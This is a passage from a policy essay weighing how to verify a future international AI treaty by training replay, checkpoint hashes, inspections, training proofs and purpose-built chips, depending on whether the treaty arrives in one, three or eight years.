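If a treaty came in one year, it would have to rely mainly on inspectors, chip counts and switched-off machines. Training replay would not be ready, and rushing it could be harmful if an untested system led to an honest state being accused of cheating. The most useful step for replay would take little effort: developers would keep their checkpoints and logs and give hashes of them to the other side, so that inspectors could examine the runs once the tools existed. Without deterministic software, though, inspectors could only ever match many of those runs approximately.

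The order of work matters most for training replay if a treaty comes in three years. Two successive pilots would just fit, provided work starts on time. Inference checks come below the joint pilot in the table because their schedule has a year or two of slack, not because they matter less. The replay room should use the prover's own type of chip, with trusted processors checking samples of the arithmetic. Replaying whole segments on a rival's hardware would be better for the verifier, but it depends on chip makers' disclosures and more emulator work, and it could easily miss the deadline. Training proofs might reach the proof-of-concept stage by then, but they would still be some way from a system that inspectors could use on a frontier run.

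If a treaty is eight years away, proofs and purpose-built chips become realistic, so the long research projects should come first. Replay could then be a way to check the prover's claims if the proofs fail or cover only some kinds of training. A chip maker's promise to document every new generation would be more useful than an emulator for today's chips, because most large clusters will have replaced those chips by 2034. Planning for such a late date is also risky. Astral Codex Ten warns that better chips and algorithms may eventually let people train dangerous AI on academic-grade hardware, and monitoring large data centres would then no longer be enough.

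Nobody knows which of these dates to plan for, so states have to weigh the risk of starting too early against the risk of starting too late. If they start a joint replay pilot now and the treaty comes in eight years, they will have spent perhaps $1 million on computing for a two-week run, plus staff and equipment, somewhat earlier than necessary. If they wait and the treaty comes in three years, they may have to choose between keeping data centres closed and accepting training declarations that they have no tested way to check.
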